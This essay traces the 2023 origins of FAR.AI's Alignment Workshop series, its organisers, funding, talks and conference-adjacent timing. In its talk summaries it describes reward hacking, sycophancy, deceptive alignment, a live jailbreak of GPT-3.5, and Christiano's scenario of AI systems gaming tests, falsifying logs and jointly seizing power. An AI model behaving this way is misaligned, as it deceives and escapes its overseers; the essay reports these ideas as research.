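# How FAR.AI's Alignment Workshop series began in 2023

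## Who organised the first Alignment Workshop?

The Alignment Workshop is a series of one- or two-day meetings at which machine learning researchers from companies, universities and government discuss the risks of advanced AI and ways to reduce them. Machine learning is the field that builds systems that learn from data, including today's language models. Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their designers or users intend. The researchers look ahead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do most intellectual work at human level or above. Some participants work at frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Attendance is selective, and applicants fill in a form about their experience and interest in alignment. In *My First AI Safety Workshop*, an account of attending the March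 2026 London edition, Lim found the standard for admission higher than expected.

Researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic, the University of Cambridge and New York University (NYU) organised the first Alignment Workshop, held in San Francisco in February 2023. FAR.AI, a nonprofit based in Berkeley, California, runs the series but probably did not start it. It first appears as host at the New Orleans workshop in December 2023. Its overview page, *Converging technical expertise to tackle AI Alignment*, lists eight editions: San Francisco and New Orleans in 2023, Vienna and Santa Cruz in 2024, Singapore and San Diego in 2025, and London and Seoul in 2026.

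### FAR.AI in early 2023

FAR.AI was, by its own account, less than eight months old when the San Francisco workshop took place. It began as the Fund for Alignment Research, or FAR, which Adam Gleave and colleagues announced on 6 July 2022 in a post titled *Introducing the Fund for Alignment Research (We're hiring!)*. Four AI safety researchers led it. Ethan Perez had recently finished a PhD at NYU, Gleave and Scott Emmons were PhD candidates at the University of California, Berkeley, and Claudia Shi was a PhD candidate at Columbia.

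The four founders had noticed that many academic and independent researchers wanted more collaborators but had no institution to hire them through, while many capable people wanted to work in AI safety but had no way to enter the field. FAR would hire such people as research engineers and communication specialists to work on the researchers' projects, free of charge at first. In *Introducing the Fund for Alignment Research*, the founders wrote that the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), an older nonprofit that supports university research groups, offered "operations as a service", while FAR offered "a technical team as a service". The post doesn't mention workshops for machine learning researchers. The closest it comes is "events management", the last item in a list of duties for a future operations manager.

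FAR also had only six full-time-equivalent staff, according to the full advertisement for that job, *Operations Manager* (2022). The new manager would be the first member of its operations team. Until then, executives and other staff had divided recruitment, finances and procurement among themselves. FAR had no charitable status of its own and was legally a project of its fiscal sponsor, an established charity called the Players Philanthropy Fund, so it could take on contractors but not employees. FAR could still have hired an operations manager and planned a workshop in seven months, but these limits make it unlikely that it convened 80 senior researchers in February 2023.

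FAR.AI dates its start to July 2022, the month of the public announcement, but the Fund had money and staff plans before then. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, recommended $425,800 for the Fund so that Perez could hire four engineers to work on misalignment in language models. When Open Philanthropy followed this with a further $463,693, it dated its earlier support to October 2021. Gleave's CV lists him as chief executive from January 2022.

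FAR.AI's current About page, *FAR.AI is an AI security research and adoption non-profit*, names Gleave and Karl Berzins as co-founders, although the 2022 announcement does not mention Berzins. The staff profile *Karl Berzins* lists earlier jobs as chief of staff at a Berlin software firm and then as head of strategy and acting chief operating officer at Advanced Navigation, an Australian robotics company. By December 2023 Berzins was FAR.AI's chief operating officer and Gleave was chief executive. It is unclear whether Berzins already held the post in February, because the profile gives no start date. Berzins is now president, and Boston Nyer is chief operating officer.

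FAR.AI described its first full year in a year-end report, *What's New at FAR.AI* (2023). It had grown to about a dozen staff, three of them in operations, and it divided its work into research, coworking and field-building, which means bringing more people and institutions into a research field. Research was under way well before the San Francisco workshop. The 2022 announcement already mentions a method for training language models on written feedback and a competition to find tasks at which language models get worse as they get larger. FAR.Labs, a shared office in Berkeley for people working on AI safety, opened in March 2023, just after the workshop, and had around 40 members by the end of the year. Open Philanthropy recommended $280,000 for it. The two field-building workshops that FAR.AI describes in the report both took place in the last quarter of 2023.

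### The accounts of the San Francisco workshop

The workshop took place on 27 and 28 February 2023, with 80 attendees. Richard Ngo, who then worked at OpenAI, gave the most specific statement about its organisers in *Alignment Workshop talks*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment researchers. The post, dated 28 September 2023, announced the release of recordings and transcripts. It credits the event to researchers from industry labs (OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic) and universities (Cambridge and NYU), and does not list FAR.

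FAR.AI has a page of its own for the event, *San Francisco Alignment Workshop*, with a shorter version of the same statement. There the co-organisers are researchers from "top industry AI labs and universities", and the institutions drop out. The wording is so close to Ngo's that one text probably derives from the other, or both from a common original, so the two hardly count as independent witnesses. (The talks listed on FAR.AI's page carry dates one day too early, 26 and 27 February. A time-zone slip would explain it, and the page's own heading and overview both give the 27th and 28th.)

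Even as a copy, the page is good evidence because FAR.AI published it on its own website, in a list of events that it presents as its series. FAR.AI had every reason to take credit for the first workshop if it deserved it, but it credited labs and universities instead, and it is neither. By contrast, *NOLA Alignment Workshop 2023* (Tan, 2024), a report on the same website, describes the second workshop, in New Orleans, as "Hosted by FAR AI".

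### Did FAR.AI start the series?

Some sources nonetheless suggest that FAR.AI organised the first workshop. Lim includes San Francisco among the cities where FAR.AI has organised alignment workshops. FAR.AI's page for the latest edition, *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026*, lists nearly the same cities, but only as the sites of "prior gatherings". Both lists omit Santa Cruz, where the October 2024 workshop took place, so "San Francisco" may refer to the wider Bay Area and to that later event. Either way, a reader who knows that the first workshop was in San Francisco will conclude that FAR.AI organised it.

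FAR.AI's year-end report provides a check on that conclusion. In it, FAR.AI wrote that it had organised two workshops in 2023, with around 150 participants in total, and described two events. One was the International Dialogue on AI Safety, a meeting of prominent AI scientists that FAR.AI ran with the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley and the Ditchley Foundation. It ended in a joint statement on AI risk. The other was the New Orleans workshop, which FAR.AI said 140 researchers attended. FAR.AI gave no attendance for the Dialogue, but the other figures are enough to test each possible pair of workshops against the total.

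| The two workshops counted | Participants | Fit with "around 150" |
|---|---|---|
| The Dialogue and New Orleans | 140 plus those at the Dialogue | Fits if about 10 people attended the Dialogue |
| San Francisco and New Orleans | 80 + 140 = 220 | About 70 too many |
| San Francisco and the Dialogue | 80 plus those at the Dialogue | Fits only if about 70 people attended the Dialogue |

If FAR.AI had organised all three workshops, its report would have counted three and given a total attendance of at least 220. FAR.AI gives the reach of its field-building events as more than 160 people in the report's summary and around 150 in the body. Tan later put attendance at New Orleans at 149, not 140. These differences are too small to suggest that the total included San Francisco. Even 160 is 60 short of 220, and using 149 for New Orleans widens the gap.

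If FAR.AI counted repeat attendees only once, San Francisco and New Orleans could together total 150 only if about 70 of the 80 people at the first workshop returned for the second. That would be a remarkably high return rate, and it would leave no room in the total for anyone who attended only the Dialogue.

FAR.AI's page is dated 1 December 2023 but describes the New Orleans workshop, held on 10 and 11 December, in the past tense, apparently because it was edited later. In the version of *What's new at FAR AI* posted on the Alignment Forum on 4 December, Gleave (2023) wrote "We will soon be hosting" about the same workshop. At least part of the report therefore dates from before New Orleans, and a count of workshops already held would have had to reach two without it. Those two could be San Francisco and the Dialogue. But FAR.AI would then have counted San Francisco, which it never mentions,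 and left out New Orleans, which it was promoting, and 70 people would have had to attend the Dialogue. The "more than 160" figure is also evidence against this pairing. It was already in the 4 December version, alongside a forecast of over 140 researchers for New Orleans, and it makes most sense as a total that included the people expected there.

The report's omission of the San Francisco workshop is arguably stronger evidence than the sums. FAR.AI wrote the report partly to raise money, asking readers to donate and setting out how many staff it could hire with more funding. A workshop with 80 leading machine learning researchers would have been among the most impressive items on the list, so FAR.AI is very unlikely to have left it out nine months later if it had run it.

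The conclusion that FAR.AI did not organise the San Francisco workshop is still an inference. FAR.AI has not denied being involved, and it could have helped with logistics, money or advice without counting the workshop as its own. Perez, one of the four people who led FAR at its launch, gave a short talk there. Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor whose lab was trialling a collaboration with FAR in July 2022, gave one of the main talks. FAR was also trialling a collaboration at the time with the lab of David Krueger, a professor at Cambridge, one of the two universities on Ngo's list. These links make informal help plausible, but they would also be expected in a field this small.

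### The individual organisers

Neither Ngo's post nor FAR.AI's event page names any organiser. Later editions are easier to trace. For Seoul, FAR.AI listed Kimin Lee of KAIST, a South Korean university, and Xudong Pan of Fudan University in Shanghai as the program committee, the researchers who choose a workshop's speakers and topics.

The best clue to who organised the San Francisco workshop is a post in which Ngo wrote that "we" were now making the recordings available and invited researchers to register for follow-up workshops. This places Ngo among the people handling the workshop's affairs by September 2023. Ngo also gave the opening remarks in New Orleans and set out the goals of that meeting. Ngo may well have helped to organise the first workshop, but Ngo did not say so in the post and could have joined the project between February and September.

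The institutions on Ngo's list do not help much to identify the organisers either, because one person can have several affiliations. For example, Sam Bowman, who spoke on the second day in San Francisco, has ties to both NYU and Anthropic, which are both on the list. Bowman's NYU homepage describes an extended leave from the university, beginning in 2022, spent mostly on leading a research group at Anthropic. One person with two affiliations could account for two entries, so even the number of organisers is uncertain. Neither account connects Bowman with the organising.

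Gleave's CV does not name the San Francisco workshop among the events he organised. It lists the 2022 and 2023 workshops of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a "Symposium on AGI Safety" in the same two years, and a social event at a machine learning conference in 2019. The symposium sounds similar, but it was already held in 2022, whereas FAR.AI calls the San Francisco meeting of February 2023 the inaugural Alignment Workshop. The omission is only weak evidence that Gleave had no role in organising the workshop for FAR.AI, because the CV also leaves out the New Orleans workshop, which FAR.AI certainly hosted.

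## Why bring machine learning researchers together in February 2023?

In *Opening Remarks* (2023), Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, said the San Francisco workshop was intended to get mainstream machine learning (ML) researchers "exposed to ideas in AI alignment". He later described it more ambitiously as a step towards "making AGI safety mainstream in ML". He thought the time was right because AI was progressing so fast that AGI was no longer hard to imagine.

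Much of the talk was about why the meeting was needed. Sutskever described alignment and ML as two fields that ask related questions but until recently had hardly interacted. Both, he said, have roots in something like science fiction. Early alignment thinkers ignored the limits of their computers and asked what would happen if an AI could do research, write programs, design chips and manage the whole enterprise, and what would make the outcome good for people. The scientists who founded ML in the 1940s and 1950s were just as bold. They asked whether a computer could learn, or work like a brain, and expected human-level AI within about five years.

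They were wrong, and the AI winter followed, a long period of slow progress. Sutskever blamed the winter for the split between the fields. Neural networks, the brain-inspired programs behind today's AI, couldn't do anything useful because computers were too slow. ML researchers learned to expect little and to admire any progress. Sutskever thought this attitude was reasonable in the 1990s and 2000s, but it lasted through the 2010s, when neural networks were getting good at vision, translation and Go. He recalled that every year people expected the progress to stop. Researchers were used to programs that could barely classify tiny images of digits, so they found questions about superintelligence too crazy to take seriously.

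Sutskever took the idea of a "failure of imagination" from *Profiles of the Future*, by the science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke. Clarke described experts who declared advances in atomic energy, rocketry and spaceflight impossible shortly before they happened, and he attributed some of these mistakes to such a failure. Sutskever wanted the workshop to reduce it among ML researchers by teaching the basics of what the alignment problems are and why they are hard.

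### Why alignment gets harder

Sutskever expected the obvious objection that ML researchers had always got their systems to do what they wanted and had no reason to think that would change. He answered it by comparing three ways of training a neural network.

In supervised learning, the network imitates examples that people have labelled, such as recordings of speech with transcripts. People understand these data well, so Sutskever saw little cause for concern. In unsupervised learning, the network finds patterns in unlabelled data, as a language model does when it learns to predict text from the internet. Nobody knows exactly what it has learned, and developers have less control over its behaviour. As evidence, Sutskever pointed out that language models still made things up.

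In reinforcement learning, a system tries out actions and shifts towards those that earn a reward. Chatbot developers use it after the first stage of training, often with a reward model, a second network that learns to predict which answers people will rate highly. The chatbot can then find answers that score highly with the reward model for the wrong reasons. Sutskever thought developers could deal with this in the near term, but he worried more about the creativity of reinforcement learning. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, used it to find new ways to play a game that people had studied for centuries. A system that pursued goals in the real world as creatively might reach them in ways that nobody understood or wanted.

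He then asked what would happen when an AI wrote a program of 10,000 or 100,000 lines, which people could test but not easily check for "fishy stuff on the inside". He said developers would need some control over the process that produced the code, because they could not rely on understanding the result.

### Between Sydney and GPT-4

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, three months before the workshop. In February 2023 Microsoft launched a chatbot in its search engine, Bing. The chatbot sometimes called itself Sydney, and it argued with users and threatened some of them. Sutskever remarked that Sydney's makers had not intended its "colorful personality". This was a convenient example for ML researchers because they could have read the conversations that same month. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March, two weeks after the workshop.

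In *AGI Safety* (2023), a talk at the New Orleans workshop that December, Adam Gleave of FAR.AI called Sutskever's talk excellent but "sensed a bit of hesitation" in it about taking AGI seriously, even though few people had done more than Sutskever to build such systems. GPT-4's abilities then surprised Gleave. The hesitation is hard to find in the transcript, where Sutskever called AGI and superintelligence "extremely likely in our lifetime, perhaps a lot sooner" and declined only to give exact numbers. Gleave may have been responding to Sutskever's delivery, or to the care with which Sutskever led a sceptical audience to that conclusion.

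### The programme

FAR.AI's event page, *San Francisco Alignment Workshop*, lists seven main talks and two sessions of lightning talks. After Sutskever, three speakers set out the problem. Jacob Steinhardt spoke about current and future models, Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy about why it is hard to assess a model that knows it is being tested, and Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center about how AI could take over. The other three discussed research. Jan Leike of OpenAI spoke about supervising AI on hard tasks, Chris Olah of Anthropic spoke about understanding what happens inside neural networks, and Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety surveyed research directions. Most of the 19 lightning talks came from university researchers. The list may be incomplete, since Christiano referred to a talk by "Rohin" that is not on it.

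The talks by Steinhardt and Christiano show how the programme led its audience from familiar failures to unfamiliar ones. Steinhardt (2023), in *Aligning Massive Models*, set out to bridge the gap that Sutskever had described. (Steinhardt also mentioned that "Richard", presumably Richard Ngo, had asked for a talk only about problems, which makes it likelier that Ngo was among the organisers.)

Steinhardt began with a traffic simulator that civil engineers use. A self-driving car joins a highway among human drivers and is rewarded for the average speed of all the cars. With a small neural network, the car learned to time its merge so that others did not have to slow down, and a somewhat larger network did this more smoothly. Beyond a certain size, the network earned a higher reward by stopping the car on the on-ramp so that no other cars could get on. Traffic on the highway then ran fast,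 and the one stationary car hardly lowered the average. If 19 cars drive at 100 km/h and one stands still, the average is 95 km/h, which is higher than if all 20 drove at 90. A reward for short average journey times might have prevented this, but the difference between the two rewards did not matter until the network was large enough to exploit it.

This is reward hacking, in which a system gets a high reward in a way its designers did not intend. Steinhardt argued that it can appear suddenly as models grow. In his second example, language models with more than about 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) tended to give answers that matched users' apparent beliefs, while smaller models did not. The larger models also answered factual questions less accurately when the context suggested that the user was less educated.

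The standard remedy was to train on human feedback. Developers first had the model imitate good answers written by people. They then trained a reward model on people's ratings and used reinforcement learning to make the language model score well on it. Steinhardt showed the effect by asking successive versions of GPT-3 how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught. The original model continued with more questions of the same kind, a version trained on human feedback answered the question, and a later one refused. Reinforcement learning, which worried Sutskever most, was therefore part of the best available method for getting models to behave well.

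Steinhardt expected problems with the method because it rewards a model for convincing people that it has done well. Raters may be unable to check a fact or tell whether advice will be good for someone in the long run. As models improve, they have more ways to get high ratings they don't deserve. Steinhardt called an output deceptive if it is misleading and earns a higher reward as a result. This definition doesn't depend on whether a model can intend anything, so it suits an audience skeptical of claims that machines have motives.

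In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano (2023) warned that the talk would be "a little bit on the crazier end" and entirely non-technical. It described a future in which AI systems run factories, write most code, trade, and would fight any war. Few people would understand the details, so developers would train each system by letting it act, measuring what happened and rewarding it if people liked the measurements. Other AI systems would do most of the monitoring. Christiano did not think such a world was bad in itself, and expected it even if things went well, but thought that if all these systems wanted to take power from humans, they would probably succeed.

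Christiano thought they might come to want it through the same reward hacking that Steinhardt had described. A system that earns its reward from measurements can do well by corrupting them. It might flatter the people who judge it, write code that games their tests, or falsify logs. If people catch and penalise it, it may learn to stop cheating, or to cheat only when nobody will find out. Christiano did not know which it would learn. A single rogue system would not get far, because other AI systems would oppose or report it. But many systems might share the flaw, each holding back only until it expects the others to join in, as people do before a coup. A war or another shock could prompt them to act.

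The audience interrupted throughout. One person pointed out that people already depend on machines, such as the power grid, to survive. Another suggested that treating human feedback as evidence of what people want, instead of as the thing to maximise, would solve much of the problem. Christiano replied that an AI built this way could still go wrong if it started from mistaken assumptions about what people want or how their feedback reflects it. He put the chance of the outcomes he described at "tens of percent rather than, like, very likely", and said that if the problems were real, he expected clear experimental evidence of them in advance.

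### Had the two fields really not met?

Sutskever's history leaves out earlier attempts to join the fields. In May 2019 the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the three largest ML conferences, included a workshop called Safe ML. Krakovna wrote in *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report* (2019) that one of the workshop's main goals was to bring together researchers on near-term and long-term safety. About 100 people came, more than the 80 in San Francisco. The organisers chose three headings that covered both kinds of work: specifying what a system should do, making it robust, and monitoring and controlling it. The topics included reward hacking, fairness and privacy.

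The papers were much less balanced than the headings. The workshop accepted 35, of which five dealt with long-term safety and fourteen with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a network. Krakovna explained that half of the near-term submissions were on this topic, so the imbalance reflected what ML researchers were already working on. In the discussions, panellists agreed that better tools for understanding networks would help with every safety problem, but one caution was that solutions to near-term problems might not carry over to long-term ones.

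The fields had therefore met before, but one paper in seven is not far from Sutskever's "almost completely". The San Francisco organisers might have preferred to choose the talks because, as the 2019 workshop suggests, an open call for papers mostly brings in work that people are already doing.

### Speakers who doubted the risk

At least two of the lightning speakers had thought hard about advanced AI and still did not find the standard account of the danger convincing, so a lack of imagination does not fully explain ML researchers' doubts.

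Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, spoke in favour of focusing on the medium term. A few months earlier, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, he and Edelman had accepted that AI would surpass people at software engineering, hacking and much of science, but doubted that it would take control. Their argument depends on the difference between short-term goals, such as designing a bridge or winning a game of chess, and long-term goals, such as running a country or taking over the world. People would have the help of AI with short-term goals, so an AI could take control only if systems with long-term goals were far more powerful than everything else in several key fields.

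Barak and Edelman gave several reasons to doubt this:

- **Prediction gets harder with time.** The world is chaotic, so beyond some point a brilliant forecaster does hardly better than a simple rule of thumb. An AI would gain more as an engineer than as a chief executive.
- **Training for distant goals is inefficient.** If each step carries some risk of a dead end, the chance of reaching a reward shrinks exponentially with the number of steps. At a risk of 1% per step, a system gets through 100 steps about 37% of the time, and 1,000 steps about once in 23,000 attempts.
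- **Short-term training need not produce long-term goals.** Developers would mostly train AI on short tasks, and a long-term goal would reliably emerge only if it helped with those tasks.
- **Useful parts may be separable.** Developers might extract powerful short-term components from a long-term system.

They also offered data on Swedish men showing that chief executives of large firms scored lower on average than doctors in army entrance tests. This is weak evidence about planning, since firms choose executives for many qualities that the tests do not measure.

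In the comments on *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, one reader agreed that takeover was less likely than not, but put the chance at 10–20% and thought the essay had missed two ways in which long-term goals could arise. The first was the mechanism in Christiano's talk. If people penalise cheating even when they discover it much later, they may produce a system that plans far ahead to avoid discovery, although they only wanted it to do short tasks. The second was deceptive alignment, in which a system that happened to acquire a long-term goal during training would have a reason to perform well so that further training would not change the goal. In another copy of the thread, Edelman conceded that extracting short-term components would probably be extremely hard. The reader's objections do not refute the argument about chaos, but they undermine the idea that developers can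 avoid long-term goals simply by giving AI short tasks.

Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, then a researcher at Google, questioned another common assumption, that a superintelligent AI would pursue one goal consistently enough to overthrow governments for it. In *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, published nine days after the workshop ended, Sohl-Dickstein (2023) suggested that more intelligent agents are less coherent, meaning that their behaviour fits a single fixed goal less well. He tested this with the help of 14 scientists. Some drew up a list of 60 animals and other organisms, people, institutions and ML models. Five then ranked the list by intelligence and six others ranked it by coherence, all without knowing the hypothesis. Within each category, entities that ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence.

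Sohl-Dickstein called this a pilot study and acknowledged that the raters were few, had similar backgrounds and disagreed widely about coherence. They may also have confused complicated behaviour with incoherent behaviour. An agent can also become more effective while becoming less coherent, because its effectiveness is roughly its total ability multiplied by the share of that ability it uses coherently. If ability grows tenfold while that share halves, the agent becomes five times as effective.

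A long comment on *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, probably by the essayist Gwern, built on the same point. Humans are much less coherent than amoebas, but they kill amoebas whenever they clean a sink. An AI could likewise harm people by accident or as a side effect. The important question is whether coherence falls faster than ability grows, and rankings cannot settle it because they don't measure the size of either change.

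Sohl-Dickstein later helped to replace the rankings with measurements. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave language models the same tasks repeatedly and measured what share of their error came from inconsistency between attempts. That share rose as the models reasoned for longer, but it had no consistent relationship with their size or intelligence. A critic objected in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* (2026) that a model that almost never fails could still count as highly incoherent, because the measure depends only on the mix of its errors. Sohl-Dickstein apologised for sloppy writing in the accompanying blog post but defended the paper. The finding about longer reasoning gives some support to the 2023 hypothesis, but the claim that smarter agents are less coherent remains unproven.

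### What ML researchers found convincing

Vael Gates and Collin Burns had asked ordinary ML researchers what they thought of the case for alignment. Gates published the results in *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* (2022), two months before the workshop. There is no sign that the results influenced the workshop's programme, but they are relevant to whether its approach was likely to work.

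Gates and Burns picked researchers at random from those who had published papers at the three largest ML conferences in 2021. About 28 read or watched eight introductions to AI safety and rated each from 1 to 7 for how much they liked it, agreed with it and learned from it. Posts by Steinhardt came first on all three measures. Talks or articles by Gates and Bowman followed, then pieces by John Schulman of OpenAI and the Berkeley professor Stuart Russell. Christiano came sixth, Cotra seventh and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith last. In their comments, the researchers asked for empirical evidence and for authors who worked in AI. They disliked philosophical arguments, speculation and an emphasis on existential risk.

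Four of the eight authors spoke in San Francisco, and three of them gave main talks: Steinhardt, the favourite in the ratings, and Christiano and Cotra, who had been rated poorly. The ratings suggest that Steinhardt's traffic simulator was a better introduction for this audience than Christiano's account of a takeover. They also suggest that Sutskever's diagnosis was incomplete, because the researchers objected to the kind of argument they were getting and wanted experiments, which more imagination would not have given them.

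The differences near the top were small. Steinhardt averaged 5.7 on liking and Gates 5.4, and a reader of *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* calculated that a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 29% of the time if the true averages were equal. Everyone also saw the texts in the same order and knew who had written them, so a respected name may have raised a text's ratings.

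A more serious problem is that Gates and Burns did not ask whether anyone had changed their mind. In the comments on *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, one reader pointed out that Steinhardt's posts barely mention alignment and make no explicit claim about existential risk, so they may have won because they gave readers little to disagree with. Another thought a gentle start might still work, because researchers who begin thinking about the subject may be more ready for the harder arguments months later.

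## How did FAR.AI come to run the series, and why beside machine learning conferences?

There are two public signs of the handover to FAR.AI, both from September 2023. Ngo's post releasing the San Francisco recordings on 28 September included a form for machine learning researchers who wanted to attend follow-up workshops. Ngo wrote of workshops in the plural, so the organisers probably had a series in mind, but he did not name a host, city or date. The recordings were on a website made for the workshop, not on FAR.AI's.

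The same month, Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $166,500 to FAR.AI for a two-day alignment workshop before NeurIPS 2023. NeurIPS, ICLR and the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) are the three largest general machine learning conferences. Open Philanthropy's two-sentence description of the grant does not mention San Francisco or explain why FAR.AI got the job. It is also unclear whether the grant came before or after Ngo's post.

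FAR.AI most likely came to run the series because it had the staff to do so. It reported in *What's New at FAR.AI* that by the end of 2023 a three-person operations team produced its field-building events, supported its researchers and ran its shared office. The San Francisco organisers worked at labs and universities and would have had to run a growing series on top of their jobs.

FAR.AI was also independent of the labs. In a 2025 job advertisement, *Senior Programs and Strategy Manager*, it called itself a "trusted, neutral third party" and said this let it create events that would otherwise be hard to arrange. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic compete, and each might hesitate to send staff to a meeting that a rival runs. But a neutral host can't have been essential, because researchers from all three had organised the first workshop together.

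The workshop grant was a fairly small part of FAR.AI's funding. Open Philanthropy lists it next to grants of $645,750 for alignment research projects and $460,000 for general support. It comes to about $1,100 per attendee, though the workshop may have cost more, because FAR.AI could also have spent general support money on it.

### The New Orleans workshop

The workshop on 10 and 11 December 2023 had 149 participants, nearly twice as many as in San Francisco. Tan counted 12 presentations, 25 lightning talks and a keynote by Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio. More than 500 guests came to an evening social.

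FAR.AI was the host but not the only organiser. In *AGI Safety*, Gleave named Dan Hendrycks, a main speaker in San Francisco, as "one of the co-organizers". In the opening remarks, Ngo said the goals were to connect different approaches to the risks of AI and to focus on concrete research directions.

These goals go beyond the one Sutskever gave in San Francisco, which was to introduce mainstream researchers to alignment. FAR.AI described the purpose of the New Orleans workshop in terms similar to Ngo's. It wanted to inform attendees about recent work and help them explore new research directions and find collaborators.

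Gleave's talk served both purposes. Much of it explained why advanced AI might be dangerous, and Gleave repeatedly told the audience whom to talk to afterwards. He pointed them to Max Tegmark, who could tell them about a website that separates the facts in a news story from left-leaning and right-leaning opinion; Alex Turner, who had proved that AI systems in some simple environments tend to seek resources; and Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who had helped to automate the search for the parts of a neural network that perform a given task.

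Gleave then explained the four themes of the workshop:

- **Oversight** means specifying to an AI what good behaviour is. The AI has to understand what a person wants and also try to provide it. One AI might want to please Gleave but wrongly think that Gleave's favourite ice cream is vanilla. Another might know that it is chocolate and threaten to buy vanilla unless Gleave paid $10.
- **Robustness** means that the AI still behaves well when it meets something unfamiliar or someone tries to make it fail. Gleave warned that robustness without oversight would produce a system that did the wrong thing very reliably.
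- **Interpretability** is the study of what happens inside a model. Developers are unlikely to get everything right the first time, so they need to find out why a model fails before they can fix it.
- **Governance** here meant technical safety standards and ways to get every developer to follow them.

The example for robustness came from FAR.AI's own research. KataGo is a program that plays the board game Go far better than any human. Gleave and colleagues built an adversarial program that found a weakness in it. When KataGo's stones form a ring, KataGo fails to detect that its opponent is surrounding them, and it loses the whole group. The adversarial program won 72% of games even when KataGo used 10 million steps of search per move, about a thousand times more than Gleave thought anyone would use against a human. One of Gleave's colleagues also beat KataGo with this trick.

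Other speakers presented research on the same themes. On oversight, Sam Bowman described debates in which two AI models argue opposite sides of a question to help a human judge find the answer. Zico Kolter showed how fragile safety training was by getting GPT-3.5 to explain, live on stage, how to hotwire a car. Roger Grosse presented a way to trace a model's output to the training data that influenced it most. On governance, Gillian Hadfield proposed a national registry of AI systems.

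The two programmes suggest that the change in goals was real. FAR.AI lists 35 talks on its event page, *New Orleans Alignment Workshop*, and none is by any of the seven people who gave main talks in San Francisco. Eight of the speakers had given lightning talks there, and four of those, Bowman, Grosse, Kolter and Been Kim, now gave full presentations. The people who had set out the problem in February mostly gave way to people with research to present. (FAR.AI's list is not quite complete, since it leaves out the opening talks by Ngo and Tim Lillicrap.)

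Tan wrote in the host's own publicity that the workshop "brought AI alignment into the mainstream". The evidence for this claim is that the participants were senior and gave positive feedback, which doesn't show whether anyone changed their research afterwards.

### The conferences beside the workshops

FAR.AI's *Past Events* lists the dates of every edition. The table compares them with the dates published by NeurIPS for 2023, ICML for 2024 and ICLR for 2025. The last two pairings rely on FAR.AI's descriptions. *San Diego Alignment Workshop* describes the San Diego edition as immediately before NeurIPS, and *London Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026) announces the Seoul edition as "co-located with ICML".

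| Date | City | Adjacent conference | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27–28 February 2023 | San Francisco | None named | |
| 10–11 December 2023 | New Orleans | NeurIPS, 10–16 December | During the expo and tutorials, ending the day before the main sessions |
| 21 July 2024 | Vienna | ICML, 21–27 July | On the day of the expo, two days before the main sessions |
| 24–25 October 2024 | Santa Cruz | None named | |
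| 23 April 2025 | Singapore | ICLR, 24–28 April | The day before the conference |
| 1–2 December 2025 | San Diego | NeurIPS | Immediately before, according to FAR.AI |
| 2–3 March 2026 | London | None named | |
| 6 July 2026 | Seoul | ICML | Co-located, according to FAR.AI |

Five of the eight editions were held beside a large conference, starting with the New Orleans workshop, the first that FAR.AI hosted. On its series page, *Converging technical expertise to tackle AI Alignment*, FAR.AI lists the Singapore workshop as taking place just before NeurIPS 2025. This is probably a copying mistake, because the San Diego entry begins with the same words. NeurIPS was more than seven months away, and ICLR opened in Singapore the day after the workshop.

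There seems to be no ninth edition yet. In late November 2026, the only upcoming events on FAR.AI's *Events* page were AI policy conferences in Brussels and Washington in 2027. NeurIPS opens in Sydney on 6 December 2026 and in Atlanta and Paris on 9 December, so a single workshop beside it would reach only some of the usual attendees. That may be a reason there is no new edition, but FAR.AI also skipped NeurIPS in 2024 and held a workshop in Santa Cruz that October instead.

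When they described the New Orleans workshop, neither FAR.AI nor Open Philanthropy gave a reason for holding it beside NeurIPS. Open Philanthropy wrote only that NeurIPS is a major conference. FAR.AI came closest in its 2023 year-end report, where it wrote that its workshops are typically for machine learning researchers. A likely reason, inferred from that audience, is that thousands of these researchers were already at the conference.

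Holding workshops beside conferences probably also saved attendees travel, and the lengths of the workshops fit this explanation. All three editions without a conference lasted two days, while three of the five beside a conference lasted one. Few people would fly to Singapore for a single day of talks, but many would arrive a day early for a conference they were already attending. Their employers or universities would often have paid for the flight already.

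When there was no conference to join, the organisers held the workshop in the San Francisco Bay Area or London, where many alignment researchers work. They went to New Orleans, Vienna, Singapore, San Diego and Seoul only when a conference was bringing researchers there. Eight editions are too few to prove much, but this pattern also suggests that travel and audience influenced the choice of location.

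The evening event in New Orleans is further evidence. It had more than three times as many guests as the workshop had participants, and most of the guests who hadn't attended the workshop were probably in town for NeurIPS. The conference thus let FAR.AI reach several hundred people it had not admitted to the talks.

However, a workshop can fill the room without a conference nearby. According to *Bay Area Alignment Workshop 2024* (2024), 160 people went to Santa Cruz, slightly more than to New Orleans. FAR.AI counted over 150 people in Singapore (*Singapore Alignment Workshop 2025*, 2025), over 300 in San Diego (*San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025*, 2025), and more than 200 in London. These figures don't measure how much a conference adds to demand, because FAR.AI decides how many people to invite.

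Organisers could instead have applied for a place in the official conference programme, but by September it was too late to do so for New Orleans, because NeurIPS had stopped taking proposals for workshops on 31 May and for socials on 5 September. A separate meeting also let the organisers choose every speaker and guest, whereas the 2019 ICLR workshop had relied on an open call for papers. The disadvantage in New Orleans was that participants had to miss the NeurIPS tutorials on 11 December.

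### A precedent in Long Beach

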